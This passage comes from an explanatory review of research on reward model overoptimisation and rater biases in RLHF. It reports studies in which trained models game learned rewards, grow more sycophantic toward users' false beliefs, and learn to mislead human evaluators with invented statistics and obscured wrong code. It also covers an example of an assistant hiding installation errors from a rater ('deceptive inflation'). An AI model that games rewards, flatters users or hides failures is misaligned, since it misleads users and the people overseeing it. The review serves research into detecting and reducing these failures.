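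But light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent, because the answers that reward models overrate most may also tend to be bad, as overlong answers are. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

### How much optimisation the data can support

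Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any one prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The developer has M comparisons and can spend K nats of KL divergence. However cleverly the developer uses them, the average gain is at most

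σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Leaving out constants, the gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), so whichever resource is scarcer sets the limit.

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality: for any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The limit from M comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The developer has no information about other answers, so they can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average.

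Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the original model, so it can raise the gold reward by at most 1.92 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 answers by their gold rewards would come close to that limit, with an average gain of 1.77 standard deviations.

The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, it is 3.26 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 4.45 for a million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by about 37%. The largest useful KL divergence rises from 5.3 nats to 9.9, and going beyond that adds risk without raising the limit.

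To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward each reward model could reach. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation, compared with 72 to 80% for a curve in √M. When about a third of the labels were flipped, the √(log M) curve explained about 95 to 96%.

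The fit is impressive but doesn't settle the rule's exact form, because for the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. The experiments also picked or reweighted answers from a fixed set rather than training a policy, and they used no human preferences. The rule sets an upper limit on gains, which explains why they level off, but a decline also requires a reward model that wrongly scores the answers it ranks highest.

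### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO can also be trained too hard, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell.

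Performance in loosely constrained runs often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better, particularly with IPO. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when the win rate replaced the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls therefore seems stronger than the evidence for either formula.

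The cause may be different with DPO, because very different policies can fit its data equally well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two comparisons. The first answer beats the second in one comparison and loses to it in the other. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy makes those two answers equally likely. The policy can give each of them half the time, or it can almost always give the third answer, which nobody has judged.

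### When a reward can't be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of when a learned reward is safe to optimise, however hard and by whatever method. They call a learned reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the learned reward and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the learned reward is unhackable.

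In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to cleaning a set of rooms that the owner likes less. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

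The robot has only eight plans to choose from, while a language model can give any mixture of answers. For the set of all such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

A reward model can rank answers in the right order and still favor a worse policy. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. A policy that always gives the middle answer scores 1 on both. A policy that gives the worst and best answers equally often has an average learned reward of 0.75 and an average true reward of 5. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward from 5 to 1.

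This is consistent with the earlier result that preference training can't lower quality when the learned reward ranks the answers correctly. Starting from the coin toss, ideal preference training would favour the best answer, so it would never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues consider every possible change of policy, and they acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

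They also prove that when the set of policies is finite, there is always an informative, unhackable reward that isn't just a copy of the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a slip in this theorem, which fails for some very simple sets. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any other informative reward must either give the same ranking or reverse it.

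*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict test, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimisation has made it worse than the policy it started from. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a best-of-n policy at twice the peak's KL divergence is overoptimised, because it has lost some of the available gain. It isn't reward hacking by this test, because it is still better than the starting policy.

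### What helps

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how well it will hold up under optimisation, so a more accurate model is not necessarily a remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. Their accuracies were nearly identical, but when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

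Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. They trained AI judges to choose between two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak performance.

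In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating under the gold model rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final version about 85% of the time. The final version also rated lower than a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, 501 to 542. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

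Another approach is to use several reward models and be pessimistic when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods are pessimistic, so an answer that one reward model scores too highly gains little unless the others also score it too highly.

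Both pessimistic methods eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling at every n tested, up to 12,500. Plain averaging failed to do so when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ensembles also improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods also needed a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone could prevent the decline, but it had to be 20 times as large and noticeably reduced the gain.

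Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic about ensembles. They used human preference data, whereas Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model. Ensembles still beat single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately. But all members shared some mistakes, and the policies exploited them. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became too short, summaries tuned for quality became too long, and assistants used formulaic layouts.

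Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory fits both sets of results. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble of them approaches one trained on the gold reward. But adding more reward models doesn't remove errors that they all share.

Fresh feedback addresses the problem more directly because raters judge the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve would predict if developers covered the same distance d in k equal rounds and trained a new reward model for each. The gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), so the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that every round goes as well as the first, which can't hold for long.

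Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF in a simulated setting and found that overoptimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next. With some ways of starting each new round, however, the policy did not recover from damage done in an earlier one, so fresh feedback does not always repair a damaged policy.

### When the gold standard is itself a model

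Most of this evidence depends on a gold reward that is also a trained model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment covers only the gap between the learned reward and the gold labels. It can't detect a gap between the labels and what people actually want.

The gold model may also score heavily optimised answers inaccurately. Like the smaller reward models, it was trained on ordinary answers, and it often comes from the same family. If it makes the same errors as they do, the measured decline will be too small or start too late. Some of the decline may also come from errors that only the gold model makes, rather than from worse answers.

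In one setting Raychev and colleagues studied, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When they used a different, much larger model to compare the two kinds of policy in two of their settings, the supposedly better kind won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

The decline also appears when people, rather than gold models, judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against a reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to evaluate the output. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and at the extreme its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

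Such experiments are too expensive to repeat at dozens of points, so they confirm the rise and fall but not the exact shape of the curve. They also measure human approval, and people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

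## What do raters reward besides quality?

Raters tend to favour longer, more confident and more agreeable answers, and a reward model learns these preferences along with the preference for correct and useful answers. Each preference has a small effect on any single choice, but training can turn it into a large effect on the policy's answers.

### How a small habit grows

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how well 23 features of an answer, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive it was, predicted which answers people preferred. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on each feature. A logistic regression on those features predicted the human choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an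 answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Strong optimisation magnifies even a slight preference. Suppose raters choose an answer with some feature 56% of the time over an equally good answer without it, and the policy initially gives both kinds equally often. After ideal training at b = 10, the favoured kind makes up 92% of its answers.

This assumes the reward model learns the habit at its true strength. But the model can exaggerate the habit, and length is the best-documented case.

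### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In one of them, WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions and preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the scores of a reward model trained on those choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after RLHF, only 2% of the increase in the reward model's scores remained, compared with about half for technical questions from Stack Exchange.

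To find out why, they tracked how confidently the reward model predicted the preferred answer in each training pair. It learned little from most pairs. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it predicted confidently and correctly, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is easy to detect, so the reward model seems to have learned mostly from a few easy pairs.

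Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-trained policy did, 141 tokens to 118, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed the content too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model added more description instead.

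Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for length, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. Using school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one, nearly three times as long. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded.

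Penalising length while training the policy can cause a different problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without such a penalty. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. Its confidence and accuracy didn't change when it was trained without the penalty. The penalised model's score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the problem.

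Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction removed the problem or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The tester also has to examine what a model writes after training against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

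### Formatting and familiar style

The evidence on formatting is thinner. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as features that can sway a reward model whether or not they help the reader.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' choices shifted by 2 to 28%, depending on the model, when the correct option was moved around a list. Scores also rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, measured by how probable the text was under one model compared with a panel of others. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Part of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since some models write better answers than others.

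### A confident tone

Confidence can change what raters believe about the facts, as well as how much they like an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and hid the instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors. The researchers checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups marked these shares of answers as containing a factual error:

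| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the assertive answers may not have been less accurate than the cautious ones. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

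A separate group of raters scored the answers' overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because higher quality may also make an answer seem more assertive.

Current reward models also tend to favor confident answers, even wrong ones. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the one without the hedge higher.

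Reward models' bias related to hedging was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, then removed the direction of the difference from the model. Afterwards, each model scored plain answers higher on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

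### Agreement with the user

In the 2023 data, matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where the two conflicted, using 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because Sharma and colleagues had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 drafts.

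Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't have been the only cause.

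*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examines preference data to consider whether the user was right, which earlier work had mostly not done. An AI grader rated how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

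| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally validating. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so the raters were often judging correctly. But if users are usually right, a reward model trained on such data may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

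Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation more strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, which is harder to excuse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for sycophantic answers is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because people favour answers that match their beliefs. Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and the overall preference for validation was higher in HH-RLHF than in Arena.

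### When a preference for agreement tilts the reward

Shapira and colleagues work out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the reference policy's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise the reward of one group relative to the other. The statistic they define is an average over all such mixed pairs:

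B = average of log(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B is the average reward of answers that agree with a false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. When B is positive, the covariance identity implies that weak optimisation makes the policy agree with the false belief more often.

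B can be negative even when most raters favour agreement, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to lopsided pairs. Suppose nine in ten corrections are curt, and raters choose the agreeing answer over them 60% of the time. The tenth explains the mistake so well that 99% of raters choose it. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time over all the pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction. If the policy starts by agreeing half the time, ideal training at b = 1 reduces agreement to about 9%, because it makes the excellent correction far more common.

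Shapira and colleagues prove the point with the reverse of this example, in which a few agreeing answers lose very badly. This protects the model much less, since with the same numbers agreement falls only while b is below about 0.1. Stronger optimisation nearly eliminates those few answers and makes the popular agreeing ones more common.

One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 correcting answers under instructions to put accuracy first. Three open reward models then scored them. On 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

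They next applied best-of-n to a different model. A larger n made that model endorse the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on prompts where it favored correction, which were the majority.

The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone as well as content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured tilt could reflect a preference for encouraging language, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. This matters less for the best-of-n test, because its answers came from a model without those instructions and still moved in the predicted direction.

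Their reward models were fairly small and old, but newer ones have the problem too. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested now favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the top-ranked one did so 31% of the time.

Replacing human raters doesn't necessarily stop sycophancy from being rewarded, although Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI judges. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model used Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, to choose between answers. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

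The instructions given to an AI judge can also make the model it trains more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers, and found innocent-sounding ones such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model with judges told to emphasise these values, and again with judges told to suppress them. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judges emphasised the values. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

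### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. On a given prompt, the penalty needed to stop training from increasing agreement is

λ = log(m₁ / m₀) / b

Here m₁ is the average of exp(b × r) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and λ is zero. Otherwise, the penalty shrinks the weight of every agreeing answer by the same factor until the two averages match, which returns the agreement rate to its starting level. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one training would produce without the penalty, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the policy learned. Calculating a separate penalty for each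 prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single one for all prompts that contain false beliefs.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing and doesn't remove what the model already had. It also depends on a detector that can reliably identify both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer accepts a mistaken premise. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its errors. A developer who could reliably tell when users are wrong would already have most of what they need to reward correctness directly.

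Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty, but there is some evidence that penalties can work. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* reports that penalising sycophancy made models' feedback on a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. But when Fein and colleagues tried the method that had worked for hedging, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or doing other damage. A detector built from a single direction in a reward model's activations may have the same problem.

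### Do raters judge the same way all day?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that a rater's rating habits may also shift with working conditions. For instance, a rater who has spent weeks on distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

If raters' moods vary independently around a stable judgement, their effects are noise that more data reduces. But if conditions push many raters the same way for a long time, averaging doesn't remove the shift, and the reward model learns it. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all have shifted together.

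It is not yet known whether this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they have not yet shown the effect in any preference data. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Testing some of the predictions requires records that only the companies hold, such as what a rater had seen earlier. Since companies could keep those records cheaply, the audit seems worth doing even if the effect is small.

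### When style is part of quality

One can fairly argue that preferring clear and friendly answers isn't a bias, because such answers are better. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may also be legitimate to reward, since longer answers can be more informative.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, once the prompt and all the other features are fixed, the expected true quality doesn't depend on it. By this test, numbered steps are part of a recipe's quality because they make it easier to follow, but numbering adds nothing to a one-line reply. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the intended standard of quality. People want warmth in a letter of condolence much more than in a currency conversion. Preference data alone isn't enough to decide, because raters who value a feature for good reasons may make the same choices as raters who are fooled by it.

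Even a valuable feature can receive too much reward. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to consider length, as long as padding alone never makes a wrong answer beat a right one. For confidence, they propose ranking answers from best to worst as unhedged and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, and unhedged and wrong. Under this ranking, confidence should raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one, so neither a fixed bonus nor a fixed penalty for confidence can be correct.

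Another useful test is whether raters would make the same choice if they knew the facts. The rater who picked the warm answer about warfarin would presumably change her mind if she learned about the risk of bleeding. If both answers had warned against ibuprofen, she might still have picked the warmer one, and that choice would need no correction, because warmth is a reasonable part of the standard for judging answers. Her mistake was about the medicine, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers made the same sort of mistake when they overlooked errors in assertive answers.

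Treating every stylistic preference as a bias can also cause errors, as with the reward models that now penalize long correct answers. Leaderboards that adjust win rates for style face the same problem. Sometimes, though, developers can remove excess length without making answers worse. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced their Stack Exchange data so that longer answers no longer won more often than shorter ones. The retrained policy gave shorter answers than the starting model, and its answers beat those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On the dialogue data, the same treatment barely weakened the reward model's correlation with length, and the new policy won only 44% of the time against ordinary RLHF.

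## Do the models become more correct or only more convincing?

Preference training can make models more correct or only more convincing, and much depends on whether the judge providing the reward can check the answers. The best-known evidence that it makes them only more convincing comes from one set of experiments, and other researchers have since argued that faults in the set-up produced much of the result.

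### The case that training misleads people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks with definite answers that are slow to check. In the reading task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two possible answers to a question, and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem (34 on average).

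The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with a common RLHF method and three different rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third. People in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

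People then judged answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Participants were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
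|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

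In each setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible evaluators. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain it either.

The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, one reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up statistics.

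Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

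### What the models had to read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading task with the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward model, and reproduced the original pattern, in which learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

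Chandna and colleagues found two likely reasons in the code. The reward model received the question, both options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether the argument's claims about the story were true. The policy received the passage cut to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable.

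A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score only 56 or 57%, so training could do little to improve correctness. A reward model without access to the passage could barely have rewarded correctness anyway, though it could still reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after, and learned reward rose too.

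The repair is weaker evidence than the diagnosis. It covers only one of the three settings, and it changed several things at once. It also involved no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers were more or less convincing than before. The reward model also had more help than most human raters get, since its new prompt included an instruction to decide whether the answer was correct and a note that a separate check would mark each quotation as verified or unverified.

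Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to give a usable answer at all. The accuracy curve in the appendix starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer.

To isolate the effect of the passages, the team withheld them as before but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. Accuracy no longer fell as learned reward rose, which Chandna and colleagues take as a sign that the original result is fragile. But Wen and colleagues' claim would still hold if accuracy stayed flat while human approval rose, and this run had no human judges to measure approval.

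The programming task had the same problem to a lesser degree. About a third of the prompts exceeded the policy's 384-token limit, and the same limit on its output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. The programming result seems more reliable than the reading result, because the reward came from running real tests and most of the problems fit within the limit.

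### A bug or a realistic condition?

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the evaluators' information on purpose, because real evaluation has the same limits. They added that the human judges in earlier experiments hadn't had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentions this choice, and that the earlier judges had other sources of help.

The reply is reasonable about raters, because reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes and many people who click on a preferred answer spend far less time than that. It is less convincing about the policy. A rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the text from the model that has to answer, and a developer who noticed that text had been cut would want to restore it. The reading experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts, but not how often that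 is the case in ordinary RLHF.

The two teams disagree less about the general risk. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They object that the reported effects are probably much larger than training on paid annotators' judgements would produce.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the three benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These measures describe the wording of the answers and don't show whether anyone formed a false belief, so they support only part of Wen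 and colleagues' claim.

### Rewarding correctness directly

An appendix to the original paper helps explain the dispute. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself, meaning choosing the right option or passing every test. People then judged the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the other rewards.

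In the reading task, this reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not encourage good explanations. The policy's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure", which counted as withholding approval. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether the program worked.

Approval was therefore a poor guide to correctness, since it rose when correctness did not change and barely rose when correctness improved. A developer who compared these models by approval gains alone would have chosen the ones trained to win approval over the ones that had become more accurate.

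Much of the difference between these runs seems to come from what the source of the reward could check. A reward model without the passage could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. With the passage, it could check the arguments against the text, and accuracy rose. An answer key could check only the chosen option, and the explanations stayed poor.

A judge who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones rewards other features that stand out, such as an apt quotation. Training then makes those features more common, by the covariance identity.

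### Raters who see only part of the result

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who know they are missing something. In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the result by its average value under that belief. RLHF then maximises how good the results look to the rater, which may differ from how good they are.

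Their examples involve an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. In a version with simple numbers, the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 4 to the user. A failure is worth −2 if the error message is shown and −3 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The average value of an installation is therefore 1 when errors are shown and 0.5 when they are hidden.

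When the assistant hides a failure, the rater sees a silent log, just as they would if the assistant had skipped the installation, which is worth 0. Suppose the rater thinks a silent log has a one in five chance of concealing a failure, and so scores it −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 1.7, and training favours it over the ordinary installation. Training would stop favouring hidden errors only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above two thirds.

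Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than the truly best policy would, and the rater overestimates its results more than they would overestimate the best policy's. The definition doesn't require intent. Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, explains in Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that it covers behaviour a policy learns by trial and error, even if the policy has no model of what the rater believes.

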